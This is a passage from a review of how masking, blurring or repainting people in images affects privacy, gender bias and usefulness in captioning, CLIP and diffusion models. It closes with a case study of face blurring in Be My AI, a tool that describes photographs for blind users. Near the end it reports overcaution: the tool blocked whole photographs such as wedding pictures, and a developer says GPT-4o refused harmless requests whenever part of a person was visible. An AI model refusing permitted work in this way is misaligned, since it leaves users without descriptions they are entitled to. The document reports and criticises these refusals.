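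Covering people strongly reduced the personal information in answers about gender, but those answers also lost more usefulness than answers about location. These findings overlap because usefulness was measured as similarity to the original answer, so a change from "a man" to "it is impossible to tell" counts as both a gain in privacy and a loss in usefulness. Someone who covers people to remove gender wants that change. The privacy score depends on whether an answer contains personal information, not on whether the information is correct, so it can't show how often a model guessed the wrong gender after covering. Covering made answers about marital status more revealing. Chaudhari and colleagues suspect that the model sometimes invented or misread something.

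Invention was common in plain masking tests by Guesmi and Shafique (2026), in *Do Not Leave a Gap*. They masked one object per picture and asked three models, InstructBLIP, BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5, to describe the result. If $O$ is the set of objects named in the new caption, and $H$ the set of newly named objects that a separate detector couldn't find in the picture, the rate of invention is

$$\frac{|H|}{|O|}$$

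The figure was between 45% and 59% on ImageNet pictures and between 59% and 63% on COCO. The hidden object never appeared in the new captions. In one example, the researchers blurred or masked chickens near a fence, and the model described dogs or cows.

Those percentages call for some caution. Guesmi and Shafique also report what percentage of the originally named objects survived in the new caption, and for masking the two figures add up to exactly 100% for every model and dataset. The figures are defined differently, so this should happen only in special cases, such as when every new object is invented and both captions name the same number of objects. The detector could also miss real objects. The examples still show that a model may fill a gap with something plausible instead of reporting the gap. The study didn't measure gender, but a model could choose a gendered word for a hidden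 snowboarder in the same way.

Smaller covers do less damage to question answering. *Beyond Blanket Masking* (2025) compared covering a whole private object with covering only its high-risk part, using photographs taken by blind and low-vision people. The smaller cover raised the share of answerable questions by 11% and preserved 26% more of the image content. Covering only part works for a bank card, where the number is in one place, but not for gender, which a viewer can infer from clothes, build and hair.

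### Answers that survive the blur

Models can also give the same answer after the visual evidence for it is gone. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* tested three models on questions from twelve standard tests, blurring whole pictures in seven steps until no outlines remained. The share of answers that never changed was 32.2% for a small Qwen model, 28.7% for a larger one and 48.1% for LLaVA. When grey squares covered up to three quarters of the picture instead, more answers stayed the same, between 48% and 65%.

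On RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, the strongest blur lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 56.8%. Among the answers that never changed, accuracy was 93.3%. Those answers should be about as accurate as the original ones, because they are the same answers the model gave for the sharp pictures. The number of unchanged answers matters more. Some may have been justified, since a blurred picture still shows that a scene is white and blue. Others came from the question itself, and without any picture the three models still got 34% to 38% of all questions right.

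One example shows how a stereotype could survive blurring. When asked what some cows were eating, a model answered "hay" at every level of blur, although the correct answer was grains. As the blur increased, the model's explanation changed from what was visible to what cows usually eat. A model that answers "a man" for a blurred snowboarder could likewise be relying on what snowboarders usually look like, and more blur wouldn't correct that.

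This can happen even when nothing is covered. The same study tested the small Qwen model on counting things in ordinary pictures and in edited ones, such as an ostrich with three legs. Of the 138 pictures it had counted correctly before editing, it still gave the familiar number for 131 after editing, although the change was plainly visible.

### When "a person" is the right answer

The best caption available for a hidden person is one like "a person riding a snowboard", which mentions them without adding a guess. Someone who favours covering could argue that these problems don't matter if models write such captions. Current models often do, including most of those tested by Marin-Llobet and colleagues, but that test's instruction was "Describe what this person is doing", so the models may have just repeated the word "person".

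The reply is right about the caption, but it weakens the case for covering people, because captions can be neutral without altering the image. Bhargava achieved this by editing the training captions, and her model could still describe what people were holding.

Neutral wording can also leave out something the reader needs. Hendricks and colleagues note that a model with no gendered words in its vocabulary would make no errors on their measure, but it wouldn't describe people the way people do. More than half of the 200,000-plus words for people in COCO's training captions are gendered. The researchers therefore also scored the models on three possible answers (man, woman or neutral), counting a picture as gendered only if enough of its five captions mentioned gender. Equalizer matched the annotators better than the other models when at least three captions had to mention gender, but it did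 worse when one was enough, because it often wrote "person".

The reader's purpose is a better standard for whether a caption should mention gender than human-written captions alone, since some of the gendered words in those captions were guesses. Gender can be necessary when a question uses it to pick out one of two people, as in "What is the woman on the left holding?" It can also matter to a blind person who wants to know what a sighted viewer would notice, and anyone checking whether a system treats women and men equally needs it. Naming a gender is a guess when a cover, a helmet or distance hides the person, and often when the person is a small child. In one COCO picture that Bhargava describes, two captions call a child in school uniform a boy, two call the child a girl, and one uses "child."

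Race is more often a guess than gender is, even when the person is fully visible, as disagreements between Girrbach and colleagues' annotators showed. Naming a stranger's race in a caption therefore needs a stronger reason than naming their gender, such as a direct question about appearance or a source that already states the person's race.

Forcing a model to choose a gender can reveal bias that doesn't show when it can use neutral wording. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, tested six recent models on uncovered photographs. When the models captioned COCO images, neutral wording counted as correct, and the error rates for men and women differed by less than two points in every model. The researchers then had the models continue phrases such as "The doctor and" and compared the probabilities of "his" and "her". On pictures of two people,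 one model's error rate was 45 points higher for women, and another's was 36 points higher for men. The two tests also used different photographs, so the missing neutral option may explain only part of the difference.

The choice of pronoun also depended on text unrelated to the picture. On a related set, one model's error rate was 27.5 points higher for women than for men. When the model was given eight example pictures with sentences about women, its error rate was 27.2 points higher for men. Neutral wording can hide such shifts, so Xiang and colleagues report how often a model mentions gender, and in one comparison they count errors only among the captions that mention it.

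### Neutralising an attribute only where the text leaves it open

*SANER* (Hirota, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same distinction between stated and unstated attributes to CLIP, which represents texts and pictures as lists of numbers. CLIP's numbers for "a doctor" may be closer to those for "a male doctor" than to those for "a female doctor". Earlier methods tried to remove gender information from the numbers for every text, including texts that state a gender. SANER tries to correct the numbers only for texts that don't state one.

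Training starts with an ordinary caption, such as "A woman is eating salad." A program makes a neutral version with "person" and one version for each gender. A small added network then adjusts CLIP's numbers for the neutral version. If $h$ is the adjusted list for the neutral text and $f_g$ is CLIP's own list for the version with gender $g$, their similarity is

$$s_g=\frac{h\cdot f_g}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert f_g\rVert}$$

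The loss is the standard deviation of these similarities, which for two genders is half the absolute difference between $s_{\text{woman}}$ and $s_{\text{man}}$ for each caption. It closely resembles Equalizer's confusion loss, but the neutral input comes from editing a sentence instead of covering a photograph. Two further terms keep the numbers for the original captions close to what they were, so "a woman" still means a woman. The method needs lists of gendered words but, like covering, no gender labels for the pictures.

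In searches for people by occupation, the more common gender made up about 70% of the top results with the original CLIP and about 58% with SANER, based on the average MaxSkew. With the original CLIP, the most over-represented racial group appeared about 1.8 times as often as it would in an even split, compared with 1.6 times for SANER. Removing the attribute's direction, an older approach, raised that figure to 2.1. SANER hardly changed ImageNet accuracy, which fell from 65.4% to 65.2%.

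Hirota and colleagues also put the corrected text embeddings into an image generator. When prompts asked for a woman in some occupation, the older approach produced a woman 58% of the time, while SANER always did. When prompts left gender open, SANER reduced the majority gender's share of the pictures for a typical occupation from 86% to roughly 78%.

SANER changes only how CLIP represents text, so it wouldn't stop a captioning model from calling the covered snowboarder a man. The model would get that word from the picture and from word patterns it learned in training. Hirota and colleagues suggest a similar correction for image features, trained on pictures without people. A slope with a snowboard and no visible rider is one such picture, and its features may already be associated with "man".

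## Generating images from training data with covered or replaced people

A captioning model can describe a covered person as "a person", but an image generator has to draw someone, and it learns how by imitating its training images. If black patches cover the faces in those images, the generator is trained to draw the patches too. Lee and colleagues' survey raises this objection in one sentence, and it is plausible given the training objective.

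### What a diffusion model learns to draw

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Training takes a picture $x_0$, adds random noise $\eta$ at strength $\sigma_t$, and has a network $h$ estimate the original. With $y$ for the caption, the objective is

$$x_t=x_0+\sigma_t\eta,\qquad J=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x_t,t,y)-x_0\rVert^2$$

*Ambient Diffusion* (Daras, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives the same formula without the caption. $J$ is a squared error that counts every pixel, so the best estimate is an average of all the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how likely each is. To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and takes many small steps, each replacing some of the noise with the network's current estimate.

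Covering a face changes a diffusion model's training target from the original image $x_0$ to a copy with a black patch. A classifier can ignore the patch if it doesn't help predict the label, but a diffusion model has to reproduce the patch to get those pixels right.

### "A woman reading"

Suppose 1,000 training pictures have the caption "a woman reading", and someone has blacked out the face in 300 of them. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, say the visible faces average 150. If $q$ is the probability, given the noisy picture, that the face is covered, the network's best estimate of the average brightness there is

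$$150(1-q)+0\cdot q$$

At the start the noise hides everything, so $q$ is 0.3 and the estimate is 105, a dim face. If the face area then comes out slightly dark, $q$ rises, the next estimate is darker, and the following step darkens the area further. By the end $q$ is close to 0 or 1, so the finished pictures show either a normal face or a black patch. A network that had learned the training set perfectly would draw the patch in 30% of them.

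If all 1,000 faces are blacked out, $q$ is 1 from the start and every generated picture should have a patch. A real generator might still draw a face, because what it learns from images with one caption affects what it draws for others, and it could have learned to draw faces from images captioned "a woman cooking". If every face in the collection is covered, it has no visible faces to learn from.

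The caption doesn't mention the patch, so a user who types "a woman reading" may get an image with a patch they didn't ask for. The caption also states the gender that the patch was supposed to hide. The generator can therefore still learn which hair, clothes and furniture go with the word "woman", and most of the stereotype remains.

If faces were covered unevenly across groups in the training data, the generated images would show the same unevenness. In the earlier hypothetical example, the detector found 95% of faces in group A and 85% in group B, so a model that matched its training data perfectly would draw a visible face for 5% of people in group A and 15% in group B.

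### Generators trained on blurred pictures

*Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) trained diffusion models only on blurred pictures, and the models generated blurred pictures. It scored them by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures as represented by an image network. A lower score is better. For animal faces, the FID was 149.1 after training on blurred pictures and 25.2 after training on sharp ones. For bedrooms, the scores were 264.2 and 26.5.

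The researchers then continued training on the sharp originals, adding noise to the training updates to protect privacy. The FID for bedrooms fell to between 42 and 44, so later training can undo much of the damage. With one of their two methods, though, they also filtered blurry pictures out of the results, which suggests that some blur remained. This experiment is equivalent to the 100% case. The researchers blurred whole pictures of animals and rooms, so the experiment can't show how often a generator would reproduce a blur that covers only some people's faces.

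*Unlocking Pre-trained Image Backbones for Semantic Image Synthesis* (2023) comes closer to that question by training OASIS, a generator that turns a map of labelled regions into a photograph, on three datasets with blurred faces. The researchers blurred the faces in COCO-Stuff and ADE-20K themselves, and used a public release of Cityscapes with faces and licence plates already blurred. OASIS is a GAN, which trains against a second network that tries to detect generated pictures, so it doesn't use the diffusion objective. The researchers compared their results with those OASIS's developers had reported for unblurred data. "Map match" is the agreement between the requested map and the regions that another program finds in the generated picture.

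| Dataset | FID, original faces | FID, blurred faces | Map match, original faces | Map match, blurred faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-Stuff | 17.0 | 18.8 | 52.1 | 47.1 |
| ADE-20K | 28.3 | 29.1 | 53.5 | 49.6 |
| Cityscapes | 47.7 | 48.0 | 72.0 | 71.6 |

The researchers conclude that blurring does harm, but the table is weak evidence for it. Map match is an average over COCO-Stuff's more than 150 kinds of region. Even if the generator never drew a recognisable person, that alone would lower the score by less than a point, so the 5-point drop probably has another cause, such as a difference between the two training runs. They also calculated the FID against pictures with blurred faces, so drawing a blurred face did not worsen a generator's score.

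Other developers have trained on blurred faces without measuring the effect. *Toward Diffusible High-Dimensional Latent Spaces* (2025) used face-blurred ImageNet for all its diffusion experiments, so it has no unblurred run for comparison. A few blurry faces in such a model's output wouldn't prove that the blurred training data caused them. *Controllable Image Generation via Collage Representations* (2023) notes that generated faces often look blurry from afar, and that diffusion models trained on ImageNet draw people's faces badly.

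### PixArt-α

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the best-known candidate, the text-to-image model in *PixArt-α*, first on a million ImageNet pictures, then on 10 million from SA-1B, and finally on 14 million chosen for their quality. They chose SA-1B because its pictures contain many different objects. Meta released SA-1B for training segmentation programs and blurred the faces in it.

Their batch sizes and step counts imply about 1.7 billion training examples from SA-1B, counting repeats, followed by about 1.3 billion from the final collection. The model therefore had ample opportunity to learn blurred faces, and then to replace them with sharp ones if the final collection had any. The experiments on design choices varied the network's structure but not the blurring, so the finished model's quality is weak evidence of what the blur did.

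A model from the middle stage would be more informative. The developers have posted one on Hugging Face, PixArt-alpha's *PixArt-XL-2-SAM-256x256*, whose name suggests that its training stopped after SA-1B. Its README file is 39 bytes long, which is only enough for a few words. Anyone could use this model to generate a thousand images of women reading and count the blurred faces, but a proper test would also need an otherwise identical model trained on the unblurred photographs.

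No published study appears to have made that comparison for a text-to-image diffusion model. The training objective implies that such a model should reproduce covers roughly as often as they occur in its training data, and the study of animals and bedrooms confirms this when every training image is blurred. How often large generators draw covered faces after training on a mix of covered and uncovered ones is still unknown.

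### Leaving covered pixels out of the loss

The obvious remedy is to stop scoring the network on the patch. With $M$ equal to 1 where the picture is covered, the error becomes

$$\lVert(1-M)\odot(h-x_0)\rVert^2$$

Training no longer penalizes the network for drawing a face where the patch was, or for drawing anything else there. Daras and colleagues point out that a network trained this way, and told where the missing pixels are, can do arbitrarily badly on them. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Incomplete Data, Complete Dynamics*, prove a similar result for models of physical systems such as weather. If training never scores a pixel, the best solution can give it any value.

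Daras and colleagues' answer is to hide some of the surviving pixels as well. If $\tilde M$ marks the original gaps plus the new ones, the error is

$$\big\lVert(1-M)\odot\big(h(\tilde M,(1-\tilde M)\odot x_t,t)-x_0\big)\big\rVert^2$$

The network is given only $\tilde M$, which doesn't show which gaps were there from the beginning and which were added. Training scores its predictions on the added gaps, whose contents are known, so it has to make sensible predictions everywhere. The paper compares this to an exam in which students don't know which questions will count.

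Training on damaged pictures works well when the damage is random. Their models learned to draw reasonable pictures from training sets in which every picture had lost 90% of its pixels. An existing generator, trained further on 3,000 celebrity photographs with added noise and 80% of the pixels missing, drew faces of somewhat lower quality but did not copy the training photographs, whereas ordinary training often led to copying. With a different corrected loss, *GSURE-Based Diffusion Model Training with Corrupted Data* (2023) reports an FID of 8.97 for small face images learned from degraded pictures, compared with 7.21 from clean ones.

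Zhou and colleagues assume that a mask is unrelated to what it hides, but a face detector covers regions because they contain faces. If it covers every face, no choice of extra masking helps, because the training data has no face pixels to score the model's output against.

In the 30% case, the method could work if the new gaps look like the old ones. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of nine blocks, two of them missing. Hiding whole blocks works, but hiding scattered pixels fails because the network can still distinguish the two large holes, where it is never scored. For the images of women reading, this would mean covering some of the 700 visible faces with patches identical to the existing ones and scoring the network on those faces.

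The method also needs the 700 visible faces to resemble the 300 covered ones, but the faces a detector misses may differ from those it finds. With the hypothetical detector and equal numbers of people in each group, three quarters of the visible faces belong to group B, so a generator trained on them would tend to give everyone a face from group B. If the method succeeded, it would restore faces with an apparent gender and race. That would suit a developer who covered faces for privacy, but not one who covered them to remove those attributes.

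### Telling the model which pictures are altered

A developer could instead add "face blacked out" to the captions of the 300 altered pictures. The network would then learn separate averages for captions with and without the phrase, so a user who left it out should get a normal face. This would not help if every face were covered, because every caption would contain the phrase. The idea follows from the training objective, but there seems to be no published test of it on covered people.

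PixArt-α's training captions may have mentioned blurred faces by accident. Instead of using short web captions, Chen and colleagues had LLaVA describe each SA-1B picture "in a very detailed manner". If LLaVA mentioned the blurred faces, the generator could have learned to draw them mainly when a prompt asked for them.

Developers can also leave people out of the training data. *GLIDE* (2021) trained a filter to remove pictures of people from the data for an early text-to-image model. In a sample of 1,024 pictures, none of those the filter let through showed people. This avoids black patches, but the model has almost no chance to learn what people look like.

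### Replacing people with generated ones

Replacing people instead of covering them gives the generator complete pictures to learn from. *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* uses a detector to outline each person and Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to repaint the area inside the outline. Repainting starts from the original image with noise added at no more than 60% of full strength, so that features such as skin colour carry over. The program then pastes the new people back in order of size, on the assumption that larger ones stand in front.

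Its researchers altered 10,000 COCO pictures in five ways and measured the FID between each altered set and the originals:

| Alteration | FID |
|---|---|
| Pixelization | 36.39 |
| Blur | 31.87 |
| Mask | 22.99 |
| DeepPrivacy2 | 6.03 |
| Stable Diffusion repainting | 3.02 |

These figures are for the edited photographs, not for images from a generator trained on them. They are still informative because a generator is trained to match its training set. A generator that matched the masked set perfectly would be about 23 points from real photographs, and one that matched the repainted set perfectly would be about 3 points away.

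The repainted people resemble the originals in more than skin colour. In one collection, a program that matches pictures of the same person succeeded on 67.8% of repainted figures, compared with 94.4% of untouched figures and 12.7% of masked ones. In a larger collection, it matched 41.6% of repainted figures. This kind of replacement therefore keeps much of what covering people for fairness is meant to hide. In *Latent Diffusion Models for Attribute-Preserving Image Anonymization*, Piano, Basci and colleagues (2024) regenerate the whole scene because an untouched background can reveal the original photograph, but they too preserve gender on purpose.

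### Balancing the people instead of hiding them

In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota and colleagues repainted people in photographs to break the link between gender and the rest of the picture. For each COCO photograph, they masked the largest person, and sometimes the second largest, and generated 30 versions with a woman and 30 with a man. They used three filters to rank the versions by how well they matched the caption and kept the original objects and colours. The top-ranked version with a woman and the top-ranked version with a man then replaced the real photograph in the training set.

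Every outline and background then appears once with each gender, so in principle neither can be used to predict gender. This also works for cues that nobody has labelled, such as the colour of a sports field, which ordinary balancing can't handle. The table compares networks trained on the original photographs with networks trained on the generated set, all tested on real photographs. To calculate the gender ratio, the researchers masked the people in the test pictures and divided the number of predictions for the more common gender by the number for the other, so a ratio of 1 is ideal.

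| Network | mAP | Gender ratio | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.4 → 66.0 | 6.3 → 1.1 | 13.4 → 7.5 |
| Swin-T | 72.8 → 71.9 | 4.0 → 1.4 | 14.3 → 8.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 76.3 → 75.5 | 4.6 → 1.2 | 18.2 → 8.2 |

Accuracy fell by less than a point, much less than with adversarial removal, though adversarial removal left less leakage. Captioning models also improved. ClipCap's score for gender stereotypes beyond those in human captions fell from 2.2 to 0.3, while its METEOR score dropped slightly, from 29.1 to 28.5. The gain for BLIP-2 is less certain, because its new stereotype score is 1.2 in the paper's text but 2.5 in the table.

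### The generator's own biases

Critics can object that replacement swaps the biases of the photographs for those of the program that repaints them. Hirota and colleagues took this seriously enough to build the filters, citing evidence that image generators dress women in brighter clothes. They then had crowdworkers compare generated pictures with 300 originals:

| Share matching the original | No filter | All three filters |
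|---|---|---|
| Objects held or nearby | 9% | 57% |
| Colour of objects | 7% | 46% |
| Skin tone | 18% | 29% |
| Gender as intended | 94% | 95% |

The filters help a great deal, but in 43% of the filtered pictures the objects around the person still looked different. If the program gives women handbags and men briefcases, it restores the link the method was meant to break. The check doesn't separate pictures of women from pictures of men, so it can't show whether this happened. The low figure for skin tone may partly reflect a fine scale on which two viewers could easily disagree, but it doesn't rule out a shift in the racial mix. Hirota and colleagues also report that an object detector was equally accurate on real and generated pictures. This shows that the objects were recognisable, but they could still follow stereotypes.

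The better reply to the objection is that leakage fell by about 40% to 55% on real photographs, so the repainting evidently added less bias than it removed, at least for gender and for these objects. Piano and colleagues found a different bias in early trials, when one version of their system tended to give several people in a picture the same ethnicity and hair colour. They corrected it by describing each face to the system separately.

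Traces of editing are harder to dismiss, because networks trained on a mixture of real and repainted pictures learned to associate them with women. ClipCap did too. Its captions mentioned 2.5 men for every woman on untouched photographs but only 0.8 on retouched ones. Training on repainted pictures alone brought the two ratios to 1.7 and 1.6, since a trace that appears equally often with both genders can't predict either.

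That solution works for a classifier or a captioning model, which can ignore a trace that carries no information. An image generator can't, because its training objective covers every pixel, including those that predict nothing. The full-body study shows repainted people with deformed hands and a woman in the background whose face is missing. A generator trained on such pictures would be trained to reproduce these defects, even if they were spread evenly between women and men.

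## A deployed system: blurred faces in descriptions for blind users

A company can also blur faces after training, each time someone sends a photograph to its model. In 2023 this happened to photographs sent through Be My AI, a tool that describes images for people who are blind or have low vision. The tool is part of Be My Eyes, an app that has connected blind people with sighted volunteers since 2015. A user takes a picture, GPT-4V (the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images) describes it, and the user can ask follow-up questions.

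OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested the tool from March to early August 2023. By September it had 16,000 testers, who together requested about 25,000 descriptions a day.

### From detailed descriptions to blocked photographs

Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand, was one of the early testers. According to a July 2023 New York Times report, reprinted by the Deccan Herald, he asked about a picture captioned "woman with blond hair looking happy". The tool added that she was wearing a dark blue shirt and taking a selfie in a full-length mirror, and he could then ask about her shoes. Later, the app stopped describing faces to him and gave a message that they had been obscured for privacy reasons.

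The company's chief executive, Mike Buckley, spoke about the problem on July 6 at the convention of the National Federation of the Blind, an American organisation. In the published speech, *Artificial Intelligence Directed by the Blind* (2024), he said the system blurred the face of the federation's president in a photograph he took. He asked how such a tool could describe the grandchildren on a holiday card.

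The events of September are known mostly from users' comments on AppleVis, a website for blind users of Apple products, below its podcast page *Introducing Be My Eyes' Virtual Volunteer* (2023). On September 8 a user reported that the tool was describing faces again. On September 11 it stopped describing many photographs, including some it had described a few hours earlier. The model was receiving a substitute image with the words "This image was blocked because it may contain sensitive content", and it described that instead. One user got this response for a birthday card from his grandmother.

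By September 15, the message said that the system had detected a face or a person, according to the AppleVis user with the birthday card. These dates may not hold for everyone, because some photographs of people still got through and users disagreed about whether the tool had ever described faces fully. But Redmond, writing for Vision Ireland, also describes a change from blurring faces to blocking any image that contained a face.

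Be My Eyes responded on September 18 with the statement *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). It said that OpenAI's system might blur faces or leave out facial descriptions because of "legitimate privacy considerations", and called this frustrating and disappointing for users. It warned that the app might refuse some photographs of people entirely, and that full facial description might not be possible in the short term.

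The next day, users reported that descriptions of people were working again. One user got a description of two adults and three children outside a restaurant, which mentioned a teal headscarf and the colours of the children's clothes. When Redmond asked what had happened, the chief executive confirmed that the feature was working and referred back to the statement. OpenAI published its system card on September 25.

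### Privacy, mistakes and a sighted person's glance

OpenAI first worried that the model would identify people. It could recognise people whose pictures were common online, such as the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not his colleagues. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times that it might also give the wrong name for someone who was almost famous. Illinois and European countries require companies to get people's consent before using their biometric information, including a map of the face.

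The newspaper also reported that OpenAI feared the tool would say things it shouldn't about faces, such as assessing someone's gender or emotional state. The system card mentions privacy, the law and possible harmful biases. Redmond's account gives these concerns some basis. He says the tool once told him someone's name without his asking, and once called someone's hair messy.

Users wanted to know what a sighted person learns by looking around a room or into a mirror. On AppleVis, a woman wrote that she and her boyfriend, both blind, had been sending each other selfies and hearing them described, and that losing this felt like having their eyes pulled out. A newly married man found that the tool blocked his wedding photographs. He wrote that his sighted wife could have described them to him, but that this was "not the same thing".

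Be My Eyes argued that it was asking for description, not identification. This is a good answer to the worry about naming strangers, but not to the worry about gender and emotion, because an ordinary description of a person often includes both. A sighted person who guesses a stranger's gender can keep looking and change their mind, while a blind user hears only the conclusion and has fewer ways to notice a mistake. Even so, withholding descriptions of every face takes a lot away from blind users to avoid some wrong guesses, particularly when a sighted volunteer on the same app could describe the same face.

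Redmond asks whether a blind person's right to a description should override a stranger's wish not to have software analyse their face, just as a taxi driver who objects to animals has to accept a guide dog. He says that neither society nor the law has decided.

Blind people also want privacy for their own pictures. *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025) lists faces and unflattering photographs among the things they may consider sensitive. *Are You Comfortable Sharing It?* (2026) notes that they value control over how their photographs are protected, which the blur in Be My AI did not give them.

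### What the blur removed and what it left

This episode provides limited evidence about bias because the blur was mainly a privacy measure and there was no controlled comparison of descriptions with and without it. Users' accounts are good evidence that hiding faces made the tool less useful, but they don't show whether blurring reduced wrong or stereotyped statements about gender, or whether the model had learned to treat a blur as a sign of anything.

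Blurring faces may not have hidden gender from the tool. In Buckley's demonstration, it described the federation's president as a man in a suit and tie standing near a podium. If the system had already blurred his face by then, as Buckley's remarks suggest, his clothes were probably enough for the tool to identify him as a man. This would fit the audit by Meister and colleagues, in which blacking out faces barely reduced how well a classifier could predict gender.

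Microsoft also blurred faces, and did so more consistently. Its announcement *Bing Chat Enterprise announced, multimodal Visual Search rolling out to Bing Chat* (2023) records that it began rolling out image input in its chatbot in July 2023. Some users who uploaded pictures saw the message "privacy blur hides faces from Bing chat". The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reports that the chatbot still suggested ways to find the person through image searches and social media. Google's chatbot Bard refused to discuss pictures of people and deleted them. In September, while Be My AI was blocking whole photographs, a user found that Bing still described everything in them except the faces.

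Microsoft also blurs faces on Azure, its cloud service for developers. In Feyisetan's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision on Azure OpenAI Service* (2023), the company acknowledges that a model can still identify a famous athlete from a team jersey and number. These are cues to identity that remain after the face is blurred, as the suit and tie probably were to gender.

The nearest thing to a comparison is a developer's question on Microsoft's support site, *Azure GPT endpoints with vision capabilities have faces in the image blurred* (De Angeli, 2025). De Angeli asked GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini about the expression on a person's face. Through Azure, the models described posture and other details but not the expression. They did describe the expression when he used them directly through OpenAI. A Microsoft moderator replied that Azure blurs faces before the model receives the picture and that developers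 can't turn this off.

This was an informal test of expressions, not gender, and De Angeli doesn't say how many pictures he tried. But the model stayed the same while the blur changed, unlike in the events of September 2023. The test also shows a false cue that affects the user rather than the model's training. De Angeli asked the Azure models whether the face was blurry and got the answer yes. This was true of the picture the models received, but a blind person checking a portrait's focus could wrongly conclude that the original photograph was blurry.

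### Refusing questions instead of hiding faces

The system card describes safeguards for the released model that restrict its answers but leave faces visible. GPT-4V refuses requests to identify people or to state sensitive traits such as age and race. It also refuses to make what OpenAI calls ungrounded inferences, which are conclusions that neither the picture nor the user's text supports, such as what job a woman has or which of several people is more dangerous.

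OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences, using examples that outside testers collected while looking for faults. One example pairs a photograph of a person with the question "What is this person's personality type?", and the desired answer is a one-sentence apology and refusal. In OpenAI's own tests, the trained model refused all requests for ungrounded inferences and more than 98% of requests to identify someone.

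OpenAI also tested how well the model could recognise gender, race and age by having it choose among five answers, and found similar accuracy for all three. It still made the model refuse most requests about sensitive traits, reasoning that equal accuracy across groups wouldn't rule out harm in use. For Be My Eyes, it was designing safeguards to let the tool describe faces and people without naming them.

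A refusal leaves the photograph intact, so the model can still describe a person's facial expression or the pan in their hand. The user also knows that the model is withholding something. But the model still receives the person's apparent gender and race, which can influence the rest of what it says. When testers asked an early version to advise a woman in a picture, it focused on body weight and body positivity. Neither refusing to state her gender nor blurring her face would prevent that kind of answer, since her build would still be visible.

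Refusals can also be too broad. In *How to get rid of the "I'm sorry, I can't help..."*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains that GPT-4o refused whenever a small part of a person was visible, although the request didn't involve identifying anyone. One complaint doesn't show how common this was. OpenAI called its refusals "fairly broad but imperfect". It left open whether models should infer gender, race or emotions at all, and whether people with visual impairments should get special consideration.

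### How newer tools describe people

After its release, Be My AI did describe people's gender, approximate age, hair and sometimes ethnicity, according to *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025). Xie, Yu and colleagues interviewed 14 users and collected 50 of the tool's descriptions, 28 of them from social media posts between September 2023 and March 2024. One participant enjoyed learning from a description that a friend was East Asian, because a blind person doesn't always know such things.

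Three participants reported problems with gender. In one case, the tool mistook a hidden ponytail for short hair and got the person's gender wrong, so it apparently relied on hair even without a blur. In another, it called a short-haired woman "a person". Xie and colleagues count this as an inaccuracy, but it was a reasonable answer if the model was unsure, even though the user wanted more. Another participant objected when the tool called someone "an old woman" because of her grey hair, and preferred "a woman with grey hair". Interviews like these can't show how often such mistakes happen.

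Replacing labels with visible features, as is commonly recommended, doesn't make a description neutral. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, asked 304 Americans how likely someone would be to use each of 316 physical descriptions, such as "a chiseled jawline", for a woman, a man or a non-binary person. Each participant rated a given description for only one of the three. For 53% of the descriptions, ratings were significantly higher for one gender than for the others. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the study's significance threshold.

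The exact share depends on which phrases are on the list. Fifty of them came from people who had just rated how strongly they associated someone's appearance with each gender, which may have led them to choose gendered features. Participants also read the phrases without any context. Still, a description that avoids the word "woman" can let the reader infer gender from a waist or a jaw, much as a blurred face lets a viewer infer it from clothes. Avoiding the word doesn't remove gender from the output, though leaving gender to inference may suit a blind user who wants to form their own impression.

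In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 418 interactions between 11 blind people and Be My AI. The app doesn't accept a question with the first photograph, so users have to begin with a general description. In daily use, the app's responses totaled a median of 160 words per interaction, compared with 10 from the user. The app also doesn't remember preferences, so someone who always wants facial expressions described, or never wants a guess at gender, has to ask each time.

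Users also have more confidence in newer tools. Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation*, built a similar app on GPT-4o and analysed 60 uses by six people. Average satisfaction was 4.15 out of 5, compared with 2.76 in their earlier study of older tools, and average trust was 3.75 out of 5. These ratings cover every kind of use, not just descriptions of people. The researchers also cite a study by Huh and colleagues in which blind participants tended to find long answers plausible whether or not they were correct. Users could easily miss a wrong gender in a long, fluent description.

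Xie and colleagues propose that the tool pass questions about identity to a sighted assistant instead of refusing them. The tool would detect when a request concerned someone's physical traits and send it to the assistant, who could take the setting and the user's background into account. Over time, the model would learn from the assistants' answers which questions it could handle itself. Xie and colleagues haven't tested this, and a sighted assistant would also be guessing a stranger's gender or race from appearance. The proposal would also bring back the obstacles Be My AI was meant to remove. Buckley told the federation that the company built the tool because some users didn't want to talk to a stranger and others didn't want to bother a volunteer.
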